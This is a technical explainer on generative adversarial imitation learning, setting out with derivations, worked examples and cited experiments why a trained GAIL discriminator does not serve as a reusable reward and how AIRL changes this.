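# Why the GAIL Discriminator Does Not Yield a Reusable Reward Function

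## How GAIL works and what a reusable reward would have to do

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent to behave like an expert from recordings of the expert at work. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* for cases where the learner can neither ask the expert for more data nor see any reward. GAIL trains an imitator, which acts, alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given piece of behaviour came from the expert. The imitator earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

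When training ends, what remains is the discriminator, a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. That number served as the reward throughout training, but it usually doesn't represent the expert's goal, as it would need to for training other agents. Most of the reasons have to do with how the number is produced.

### States, actions, rewards and two kinds of learning from an expert

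In reinforcement learning, a task is a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s,a), which is a single number. The environment's dynamics give the next state, often with some randomness. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

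The environment supplies the states, actions and dynamics, but somebody has to write the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose designers added together a bonus for staying upright, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort. A badly chosen combination produces unwanted behaviour. Demonstrations are often easier to obtain than a good reward function.

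Demonstrations can be used to learn the expert's behaviour, through imitation learning, or a reward, through inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats the expert's recorded action in each state as correct and fits a policy to these examples. A small mistake takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing, and the mistakes compound. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains an agent on that function. Many reward functions meet this condition. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so any workable method needs a further criterion for choosing among rewards.

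Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name two uses for a learned reward: optimising it again in a new environment, and inferring what an agent intends. Ho and Ermon, by contrast, argued that the learner's goal is often just to act like the expert, and that researchers judge many inverse methods by the resulting behaviour anyway. For that goal, learning a reward first is indirect and takes a lot of computation, so they designed GAIL to skip it.

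### One round of training

GAIL repeats the same four steps, typically for hundreds of rounds.

1. The current imitator acts in the environment, and the program records the state-action pairs it visits. Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs per round on their simulated robots.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of expert pairs, labelled 1, and fresh imitator pairs, labelled 0. Its output D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. The loss is −log D on an expert pair and −log(1−D) on an imitator pair, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal.
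3. A formula converts D into a reward for each pair the imitator visited.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more of this reward. Ho and Ermon used one that limits how far the policy can move in a single round, because the policy gradient, the estimated direction of improvement, is noisy.

GAIL uses far less data from the expert than from the imitator. Four expert recordings of about fifty pairs each were enough for several of the robots, while the imitator generated 25 million pairs (75 million for the humanoid). The objective can also include a bonus for acting randomly, whose coefficient λ is called the entropy weight. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except the reaching arm.

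Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates a training round with made-up scores. The discriminator gives an expert trajectory 0.9 and the imitator's trajectory 0.3. The policy update produces a new trajectory that scores 0.7. After the discriminator retrains, that score falls to 0.5, even though the trajectory itself has not changed. This is harmless inside the loop, since the score only has to point the imitator in a useful direction for its next small step. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function". But for anyone who wants to keep the score, it is unclear which round's number to trust.

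### What the discriminator measures

To say exactly what D converges to, one needs the occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

If a policy always visits a state-action pair at steps 0 and 2 and at no other step, the pair's occupancy is 1 + γ², or about 1.98 at γ = 0.99. The expected return of a policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) · r(s,a) over all pairs. Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy measure, written ρ_E, has copied the expert. Some papers, including *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that it sums to one. This makes no difference below, where only the ratio of two occupancies matters.

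Now hold the imitator still and let the discriminator train for as long as it likes on equal amounts of data from both sides. For a single pair, training pushes D to maximise

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1−D).

The slope of this expression is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1−D), which is zero at

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this result for the data-generating method on which GAIL is modelled. Rearranging gives D/(1−D) = ρ_E/ρ_π, and taking logarithms,

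log D − log(1−D) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

The left side is the log-odds of D. With the best possible discriminator, the log-odds for each pair equal the log of the ratio of expert visits to imitator visits. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the imitator does, D is 0.75 and the log-odds are log 3, about 1.10.

The formula contains no term for the task. A pair scores high because the expert visits it more often than the current imitator does, whatever the expert's reason, and D approaches 1/2 as the imitator comes to match the expert. For pairs that neither ever visits, the ratio is zero over zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for these pairs, but no training data constrained it. A new agent, or an old one in a changed environment, may well visit them.

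Real discriminators only approximate the formula because they have limited capacity and are trained on finite data. In Ho and Ermon's algorithm, they also take only one gradient step per round, so they lag somewhat behind changes in the imitator.

### Three reward formulas and a trap in the notation

The conversion from D to reward comes in three common forms. Logarithms are natural.

| Form | Reward | Range | At D = 1/2 | At D = 3/4 |
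|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1−D) | never below zero | +0.693 | +1.386 |
| Negative | log D | never above zero | −0.693 | −0.288 |
| Log-odds | log D − log(1−D) | either sign | 0 | +1.099 |

All three forms rise with D, so they rank pairs in the same order, from least to most like the expert's. The log-odds form is the sum of the other two. The forms differ in where their signals are strong. According to Chirra and colleagues, the positive form mainly rewards the imitator for going where it has gone too little, the negative form mainly penalizes it for going where it has gone too much, and the log-odds form does both equally. The positive form has no upper limit in theory, but according to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), programmers cap it in practice by not letting 1−D fall below some small constant.

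The original GAIL uses the positive form, though this is easy to miss in the paper. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the *imitator*, and they treat log D as a cost to minimize. The corresponding reward is −log D, which becomes −log(1−D) in the convention used here, where D is the probability that the pair came from the expert. Santana notes that most modern code labels the expert 1. A programmer who copies "log D" from the paper into such code as the reward accidentally gets the negative form, which makes the reward negative at every step instead of positive.

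Published papers do mix up these conventions. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) includes a correction to an earlier version, which had argued against a "GAIL-style" reward of log D when the right translation into the paper's notation was −log(1−D). The researchers had not tested the corrected reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank define D as the probability of the expert, list GAIL's reward as log D in a table, and then use the log-odds form for GAIL in their own experiments. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) print the training objective in Ho and Ermon's convention and the rewards in the other one. "GAIL" in a results table can therefore mean any of the three reward forms, and readers have to check which one was used before drawing conclusions.

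### How an episode ends

The sign of the reward matters most when episodes can differ in length. An episode is one run from a starting state, and it can stop for two quite different reasons. A terminal state ends it because of something that happened in the task: the robot fell over, or reached the goal. A time limit ends it because somebody decided that a thousand steps were enough. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the Gymnasium library of test environments, sets out what a learning algorithm should do in each case. After a terminal state no reward follows, so the future is worth zero. At a time limit the agent could have carried on, and the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward it would have collected. (If the deadline is part of the task itself, reaching it counts as a terminal state, and the agent has to be able to observe how much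 time remains.)

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued for this distinction and showed that respecting it can improve performance considerably. Many programmers still ignored it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm handled the two cases correctly.

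The zero reward after a terminal state is a deliberate part of a hand-written reward, but nobody chose it to suit a reward made from a discriminator. The positive form of the discriminator reward is always above zero, so the formula alone can lead an agent to prolong an episode (survival bias). The negative form is always below zero, which can lead the agent to end the episode early (termination bias). Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for an artificial absorbing state, which the agent enters after a terminal state and never leaves.

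Fixed-length episodes, which always run for the same number of steps, remove the opportunity. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library that includes GAIL, also recommends them because a terminal condition reveals information about the task, since designers choose it to mark success or failure. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, or MountainCar, where it ends at the top of the hill, an agent can solve the task once it has the sign of the reward right, which is one bit of information. The library refuses by default to train GAIL on variable-length episodes. However, Chirra and colleagues fixed the length at 1,000 steps for their simulated robots but left it variable in a set of small video games, because fixing it there made performance much worse.

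### Four tests of reuse

A reusable reward is a fixed function that can still be used to produce or recognise the intended behaviour without the imitator it was trained with. A reward can work for one use and be useless for another, so it helps to keep four tests separate.

The mildest test is to freeze the discriminator's weights, train a new policy from scratch in the same environment, and see whether it ends up behaving like the expert. This is hard because the new policy starts with clumsy behaviour that the previous imitator stopped producing many rounds earlier, so the final discriminator has not recently been trained on it.

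A harder test is to train an agent under changed dynamics, where the goal is the same but a wall has moved or a leg no longer works. A reward should be more useful here than a copied policy, which can only repeat the old behavior. Fu and colleagues make this precise by calling a reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if, under every one of them, it leads to the same best policy as the true reward.

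Another test of a reward is whether it can score the behaviour of other agents, without any training. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes a direct way to do this, which is to save GAIL's discriminator every five rounds and use each saved copy to score data from a separate agent that learned from the true reward. A sound reward would score that agent's good runs above its bad ones.

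Last, a person might read the reward to learn what the expert wanted, for instance by plotting it over a maze and looking for a peak at the goal. A reward that works for other purposes may still fail at this one. For example, a reward could be 1 when the agent does exactly what the expert did in that state and 0 otherwise. In fixed-length episodes, this reward could train a new agent well in the original environment, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the goal.

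Ho and Ermon aimed to learn a policy and did not promise that GAIL's discriminator would pass any of these tests. On most of the simulated robots, the imitator nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%, it matched the expert. Because GAIL's goal is a policy, Fu and colleagues do not count it as inverse reinforcement learning. Others describe it more loosely. Kostrikov and colleagues write that GAIL can learn a "robust reward function" from as few as 200 expert steps, but a few pages later they write that its rewards "might not correspond to a true reward".

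## The discriminator's score as the imitator comes to match the expert

Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator "unsuitable as a reward" because "at optimality, it outputs 0.5 uniformly across all states and actions". This is nearly right. The value of 0.5 follows from how Ho and Ermon constructed GAIL, but so do three exceptions. The score is not completely uniform if the imitator earns a bonus for acting randomly. It can take any value at state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the imitator visits. And a discriminator trained on few demonstrations can memorise them and keep giving scores far from 0.5.

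### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

Ho and Ermon begin with a form of inverse reinforcement learning known as maximum causal entropy. They write it with costs, c(s,a), which are rewards with the sign reversed. An agent facing a cost function chooses the policy that minimises its expected total cost minus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the policy's entropy H(π), the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s). Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost function under which the expert does best compared with such an agent:

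maximise over c: [ min over π of ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) ] − E_E[c]

Here E_π[c] is the expected total cost of policy π, and E_E[c] is the expert's.

The problem becomes easier with occupancy measures in place of policies. Expected total cost is then just the sum of ρ(s,a) · c(s,a) over all pairs. A set of linear equations, one per state, picks out the occupancy measures that some policy can really produce: the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. Ho and Ermon also prove that entropy is a strictly concave function of ρ, so for any given costs there is exactly one best occupancy measure. Collecting the terms gives

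−H(ρ) + Σ c(s,a) · (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)).

This is the Lagrangian of a different problem, finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's on every state-action pair. A Lagrangian adds each constraint's violation to the objective, weighted by a multiplier. Here there is one constraint per pair, ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a), and c(s,a) is its multiplier. Minimising over ρ with the multipliers fixed is ordinary reinforcement learning, and adjusting the multipliers is inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the dual of matching occupancy measures, and the cost function it recovers is the set of multipliers, or dual variables, at the optimum.

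This kind of duality holds only under certain conditions. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and one reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper asked them to state the remaining conditions explicitly. Those conditions matter, for instance, when the expert never takes some action, because no finite penalty makes an agent that is rewarded for entropy avoid that action completely.

A reward in this sense makes an entropy-seeking agent visit each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does in one particular environment, which is not the same as describing a goal. It still carries information about how often the expert takes each action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that in a single choice, an agent with an entropy bonus of weight one takes each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value. For such an agent to choose as the expert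 does, the reward for each action has to be log π_E(a), plus any constant, so common actions get higher rewards than rare ones.

Without the entropy bonus, a reward of zero everywhere would do just as well. The rewards are informative because they have to counteract the bonus, which pulls the agent away from the expert's behaviour. This also matters for GAIL.

### How the costs become a classifier

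Exact matching is useless with real data. A few recordings leave most pairs in a large environment with a count of zero, and exact matching would forbid the imitator to visit any of them. There would also be as many constraints as there are pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a penalty on the cost function, the regulariser ψ(c), from the objective of inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that an agent trained on the resulting costs ends up with the policy that minimises

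−H(π) + ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E), where ψ\*(x) = max over c of [ Σ c(s,a) · x(s,a) − ψ(c) ].

The convex conjugate ψ\* of the cost penalty ψ measures how much the two occupancy measures differ, so choosing a penalty also determines how mismatch is measured. A constant penalty requires the two to match exactly. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of hand-picked features gives older methods, which scale well but may fail to imitate if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour.

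GAIL's own regulariser requires every cost to be below zero and charges the following amount, averaged over the expert's data:

g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c)

The formula looks arbitrary until one puts it into ψ\*. For a single pair, the quantity to maximise is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) · c − ρ_E · g(c) = ρ_π · c + ρ_E · log(1 − e^c).

Because c is negative, e^c lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Writing e^c as 1 − D turns the right-hand side into

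ρ_π log(1−D) + ρ_E log D,

which is exactly the discriminator's training objective. Searching for the best cost function and training a classifier are now the same task. The reward is −c, or −log(1−D), the positive form. Ho and Ermon arrived at g by working backwards from the standard loss for training classifiers, and they show that other classification losses would lead to other measures of mismatch.

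With the best discriminator, D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the sum of this objective over all pairs equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2 and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The divergence is zero if the two occupancy measures are equal and positive otherwise. GAIL minimises this divergence minus λH(π), where λ is the entropy weight.

### Where the one half comes from

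When ρ_π equals ρ_E, the formula for the best discriminator gives D = 1/2. The regulariser leads to the same answer in a more revealing way. At a perfect match, ρ_π − ρ_E is zero, so the term that contains the comparison with the expert vanishes whatever the costs are. Only the penalty g(c) is left, and its slope,

−1 + e^c/(1 − e^c),

is zero at e^c = 1/2. The regulariser is therefore at its smallest when every pair in the expert's data has the same cost, −log 2. Once the imitator matches the expert, nothing pulls the costs apart any more, and the penalty settles them all at one value. The positive form then pays 0.693 for every step and the log-odds form pays zero. In fixed-length episodes every policy that stays on these pairs earns the same return, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the expert's behaviour to any other mixture of the same actions. Kang likewise concludes that GAIL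 does not recover a reward and that the discriminator is uninformative at a perfect match.

The score from an earlier round, before it went flat, is not a reusable reward either. The log-odds are then the log of a ratio of visits. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the inverse reinforcement learning library econirl, calls this "a density-ratio object, not a Bellman reward". The Bellman equation links the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Matching visits makes this equation hold at most on average over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, not at each pair, so a positive error in one region can cancel a negative one elsewhere.

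The ratio can give useful and useless actions the same score. Suppose a building has two rooms. The expert always reaches the second room, while the imitator gets there in one episode out of four but then behaves exactly like the expert. The expert visits every state-action pair in that room four times as often as the imitator, so each pair has D = 0.8 and log-odds of 1.39. If the expert does something useful there and also fidgets, both actions score 1.39, because the score reflects only how often the imitator reaches the room compared with the expert.

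### One state and two actions

The smallest example has one state, so where the agent goes doesn't matter. The expert picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. For each action, the ratio of the expert's visits to the imitator's is the ratio of their probabilities of picking it, π_E/π, and the log-odds reward is log(π_E/π).

| Imitator picks A | D for A | D for B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
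|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.643 | 0.167 | +0.588 | −1.609 | 0.204 |
| 80% | 0.529 | 0.333 | +0.118 | −0.693 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.486 | 0.667 | −0.054 | +0.693 | 0.009 |

The expert stays the same in every row. When the imitator picks A and B equally often, A scores 2.20 higher than B. The gap shrinks to 0.81 when the imitator picks A 80% of the time, and at 90% the two scores are equal. At 95%, B scores higher, even though the expert mostly avoids it. This is the right signal for that imitator, because it picks B too rarely. The score shows which way to correct the current imitator rather than how good each action is.

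A new agent trained on one of these scores, frozen and with no entropy bonus, will always choose the higher-scoring action. With the scores from the first two rows, it always picks A. With the score from the third row, it may learn any mix of the two, and with the score from the last row, it always picks B. None of the scores reliably gives 90% A and 10% B. Using the score from the round with the best imitator doesn't help either. Apart from the perfect match, the 95% imitator is the closest to the expert by GAIL's own measure, but its score has the worst effect. Changing the reward formula doesn't change the ranking.

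Something similar happens in larger environments. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) examines adversarial motion priors, a close relative of GAIL whose discriminator scores the move from one state to the next instead of a state and an action. In one experiment, the demonstrations followed an L-shaped route through a maze to a goal. The researchers picked a fixed state and plotted the reward for every state reachable from it at several points in training. The maze, goal and demonstrations stayed the same, but the rewards kept changing because the discriminator lowered its score wherever the current policy went.

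The training labels cause part of this. When the imitator does exactly what the expert did, the expert's copy is still labelled 1 and the imitator's 0. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) point out that as an agent improves, more of its episodes accomplish the task, but the discriminator still has to give them low values. They hypothesised that this inconsistent signal would impede learning, and their experiments supported this. Arulkumaran and Lillrank describe the same feature as a penalty on the imitator's own past behaviour, which makes sense only while that behaviour is worse than the expert's.

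*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) proposes using a trained discriminator to find where in the state space the policy resembles the expert and where it does not. This use fits the picture better, because the score is informative as a diagnosis of one imitator in all four rows of the table, including the third, where it correctly indicates that there is nothing left to fix.

### What the entropy bonus leaves behind

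In the original matching problem, the Lagrange multipliers were informative because the entropy bonus pulled the agent away from the expert. The same happens in GAIL when λ is above zero. The objective then generally favours an imitator somewhat more random than the expert, so the discriminator's score cannot become completely flat.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, prove a version of this. They treat training as a system of differential equations for D and π, and ask whether the system stays put once the imitator equals the expert and D is one half. With λ at zero it does. With λ above zero the discriminator stays where it is but the policy drifts away. In their simplified one-step version, the pressure to take an action more often includes the term −λ log π(a|s), which is larger for rarer actions. At the 90/10 match it is 0.105λ for A and 2.303λ for B, so the imitator drifts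 towards B. (The paper describes D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, but its equations use Ho and Ermon's reversed labels.)

How far does the imitator drift, and how much reward remains? The calculation that follows is the author's own and not a published result. Take the log-odds form and a discriminator that is always at its best, so that the reward of action a is log π_E(a) − log π(a). The imitator stops shifting probability between the actions when the reward and the entropy pressure add up to the same amount for each:

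log π_E(a) − log π(a) − λ log π(a) = constant

Solving for π shows that the imitator settles at probabilities proportional to π_E(a)^(1/(1+λ)). The reward that remains is

λ/(1+λ) · log π_E(a) + constant.

| Entropy weight λ | Imitator picks A | Remaining gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 89.8% | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.10 |

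The full gap in log π_E is 2.20, so the reward gap at λ = 0.1 is about a tenth of that. The positive form gives a less tidy equation but a similar result. At λ = 0.1, the imitator picks A 86% of the time and the reward gap is 0.18.

In principle, even a tiny gap is enough for reuse. A new agent trained on the frozen log-odds score with the same λ responds to the gap divided by λ. In this example, if the score is exact, it ends up with the same probabilities as the old imitator for any λ above zero. Without an entropy bonus, it picks A every time. But dividing by λ also magnifies the discriminator's errors. At λ = 0.001, the values of D for the two actions differ by about 0.0005. An error of that size in the wrong direction would cancel the gap and leave the new agent choosing at random, and a larger one would make it prefer B. A neural network trained on samples is unlikely to be accurate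 to three decimal places.

Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus only on the reaching arm, so for nearly all their experiments it gives no reason to expect anything but a flat discriminator score when the imitator matches the expert perfectly. On the reaching arm, they tried weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. With four demonstrations, the average returns were −67, −32 and −47 respectively, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for a random policy. The improvement from 0 to 0.001 was statistically significant, but behavioural cloning did much better, at −11. With 18 demonstrations, all three settings came within about four points of the expert. A reviewer of the paper wondered whether entropy needed so large a role in the theory.

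Luo and colleagues regard the entropy bonus as essential for exploration and wanted to keep it while stabilising training. Their practical method adds a penalty proportional to (D − 1/2)² to the discriminator's objective, which pushes the score towards one half. On a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary GAIL reached an average return of 2,087 (standard deviation 187), while GAIL with the penalty reached 2,411 (standard deviation 21), against 2,408 for the expert. In a more recent variant of GAIL, the penalty also more than halved the distance between the imitator's and the expert's state distributions on all five robots. Flattening the score improved imitation, which weakens the case for treating a good imitator as evidence that its discriminator has captured the expert's goal.

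### Pairs that neither side visits

The claim that the discriminator returns 0.5 for "all states and actions" is too broad. Arulkumaran and Lillrank write that a fully trained discriminator returns 0.5 for pairs from both policies. For AIRL, a relative of GAIL with a specially structured discriminator, econirl likewise limits the claim that D is one half to the "matched support", the pairs that both the expert and the imitator visit.

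For state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the imitator visits, the ratio of visits is zero over zero, so it doesn't determine D. GAIL's regulariser doesn't determine D there either, because it is an average over the expert's data. Adding a third action, C, that neither the expert nor the trained imitator ever takes shows how this can affect a reward.

In practice, the score of C depends on the history of training. An untrained imitator might take C a third of the time, and the discriminator would learn to score it close to zero. As the imitator stops taking C, the action disappears from the new training data. The network's weights still change to fit A and B, which also changes the score of C. Suppose it ends up at 0.8. The log-odds reward of C is then 1.39 while A and B earn zero, so a new agent that maximises the frozen score will take C every time. During GAIL's own training,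 the imitator would try C, the next batch would contain it with the label 0, and its score would fall. A frozen discriminator is no longer updated, so the score stays at 0.8 however often the new agent takes C.

Programmers can keep the imitator's old data and continue training the discriminator on it. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) did this with AIRL in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* to make training more stable. This should keep the score of C low for longer. But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mix of past imitators, so its score still depends on how training happened to go. The scores of actions that no imitator tried also remain undetermined.

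Diwan and colleagues measured how such a score behaves away from the data. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk using adversarial motion priors, then gave the discriminator the expert's recorded motions with increasing amounts of noise added. On average the score fell as the motions moved further from the originals, so it still carried some information there. But at every distance its standard deviation was large compared with its mean. The average trend does not make the score a reliable reward, because a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the highest values it can find, and with so much scatter many of those will be errors.

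### Memorised demonstrations

The calculations above assume that the expert's visit frequency for each state-action pair is known. In practice, the discriminator is trained on only a small set of recordings. A simulated robot's state consists of dozens or hundreds of numbers with many decimal places, so an imitator will almost never reproduce a recorded state exactly. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore memorize the recordings and output nearly 1 for them and nearly 0 for everything else, even if the imitator's policy is identical to the expert's.

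*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that in practice the discriminator could always tell the expert's data from the policy's unless noise was added to the expert data. The noise helped most when there were few expert examples.

In another experiment with the walking humanoid, Diwan and colleagues stopped updating the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million training samples and retrained the discriminator to separate its motions from the expert's. Each time, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations. The score for the policy's motions and the slope of that score both dropped to zero, so small improvements in the motion would no longer have earned more reward. This matches an earlier theorem about generative adversarial networks that if two sets of data lie on thin, non-overlapping surfaces in a high-dimensional space, a perfect classifier exists and is flat on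 both. But the experiment does not show that the discriminator memorised anything. Full training on the walking task took 60 million samples, so even the best of these policies may still have moved visibly differently from the expert.

Tucker and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training AIRL on eight recordings of an expert playing a video game, then showing the discriminator new recordings of the same expert. If the imitator has matched the expert, a discriminator that has learned only general features should misclassify about half of the new material. An error rate above 50% suggests that it has memorised the old recordings. On both games they tested, training the discriminator on larger batches greatly lowered the error rate, though some memorisation remained. On Enduro, a car-racing game, using a compressed description of the screen helped even more. It gave a lower error rate with 1,024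 frames than raw images did with about sixteen times as many. The imitator played Enduro far worse than the expert, so a sound discriminator should have easily recognised the new expert recordings and had an error rate well below 50%.

When the discriminator has memorised the expert's recordings, its score varies widely but captures what the expert wanted no better than a flat score would. The score is high for the recorded behaviour and low for anything else the same expert does. A new agent can score well only by reproducing the recordings, even if it does the task well, and the score gives it no direction for getting closer to them.

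Even a discriminator that generalises may rely on features that have little to do with the task. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue, with human replies as the demonstrations. The discriminator effectively separated human sentences from generated ones, but an inspection of the generated replies with the highest and lowest rewards found that it assigned value to the mere presence of words and punctuation. Those features help identify who wrote a reply but are a poor guide to its quality.

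Accuracy close to 50% does not prove that the imitator is good either. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a table-top game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Late in training the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the log 2 ≈ 0.693 expected from guessing. Yet the imitator drifted passively to the centre of the board and often lost points by steering its own peg into the goal, although by the textbook account it should have been nearly indistinguishable from the expert.

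The researchers had limited the discriminator by freezing it whenever its accuracy on the imitator's data exceeded 75%. Measures of this kind are common. Arulkumaran and Lillrank, for example, penalise steep slopes in the discriminator to prevent overfitting. Such measures also keep the discriminator's output closer to one half. How far a finished discriminator's output is from one half therefore depends on the size of the network, the number of recordings and the strength of these measures, as well as on the imitator.

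Sohm and colleagues still found an interpretable pattern in their nearly flat score. They took recorded game situations, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and scored each version. The log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09 (D from 0.50 to 0.52), but they fell with every increase in distance. The hand-written reward used to train the expert also included a term for staying near the ball. The researchers suggest that people who struggle to design a reward could examine a GAIL discriminator for such hints, even when it fails as a reward itself. They are cautious about why it failed. The imitator's commands were up to five times as fast as the expert's, so the discriminator may have relied on speed alone.

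The hint also has the same weakness as the two-action example. The discriminator learned that the expert stays closer to the ball than an imitator that sits in the middle of the board. If the imitator instead chased the ball more closely than the expert does, the best discriminator would penalize closeness, and the same test would show the opposite slope.

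## The shifted maze and the disabled ant: rewards moved to a changed environment

GAIL's discriminator has to express both the expert's behavior and the current imitator's behavior in a single number. The imitator's behavior doesn't need to be learned, because a program can compute the imitator's probability of taking any action. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proposed writing that probability into the discriminator as a fixed term, so that the network only has to learn about the expert. Fu and colleagues built on this proposal in their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and tested the resulting rewards in environments that differed from the one in which the expert had acted.

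### A reward inside the classifier

Finn and colleagues worked with whole trajectories. If the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability p(τ) and the imitator produces it with probability q(τ), the best discriminator is p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator learns the whole fraction. Finn and colleagues insert the known q(τ) and let the network learn only p(τ), which they write as exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is a learned cost and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In code, this means subtracting log q(τ) from the network's output just before converting it to a probability. The best cost function then doesn't depend on the imitator. GAIL's discriminator has no separate q(τ) term, so its cost, they write, "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered".

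Finn and colleagues did not run this method. Fu and colleagues did, under the name GAN-GCL, and it imitated the expert poorly on every task except a simple pendulum. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah it scored −671, while GAIL scored 1,643. A discriminator that judges whole trajectories overfits easily, they found. AIRL therefore applies the same construction to single steps:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

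The log-odds of this D are f(s,a) − log π(a|s), and AIRL pays them to the imitator as its reward. When the imitator matches the expert, D is one half, as in GAIL, and the reward is zero. But D can only be one half if exp f equals π, which by then equals π_E. So

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

After the training signal has vanished, f is still nonzero. In the earlier one-state example with the 90/10 expert, f is −0.105 for A and −2.303 for B. These values fit all four imitators in that example, because only the subtracted log π differs between them. A new agent trained on f from any round, with an entropy bonus of weight one, picks A 90% of the time.

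With several states, f depends on the imitator until the end of training. The best discriminator then gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(expert's visits to s / imitator's visits to s).

In the earlier building with two rooms, every action in the second room would get an extra 1.39 until the imitator reached that room as often as the expert. The whole-trajectory version has no such term. Kang therefore treats the step from trajectories to single transitions as a convenient local substitute rather than an exact derivation.

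### Shaping, and two actions that swap their effects

Fu and colleagues identify log π_E with the expert's advantage function, which measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. Suppose the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight one. Its probability of taking an action is then exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking the action and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in the state at all. If the reward depends only on the state, and action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, this gives

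log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

AIRL's f is therefore the true reward plus a difference between the values of two states. Adding such a difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state, is called shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) added at the first step cancels the γΦ(s₁) subtracted at the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

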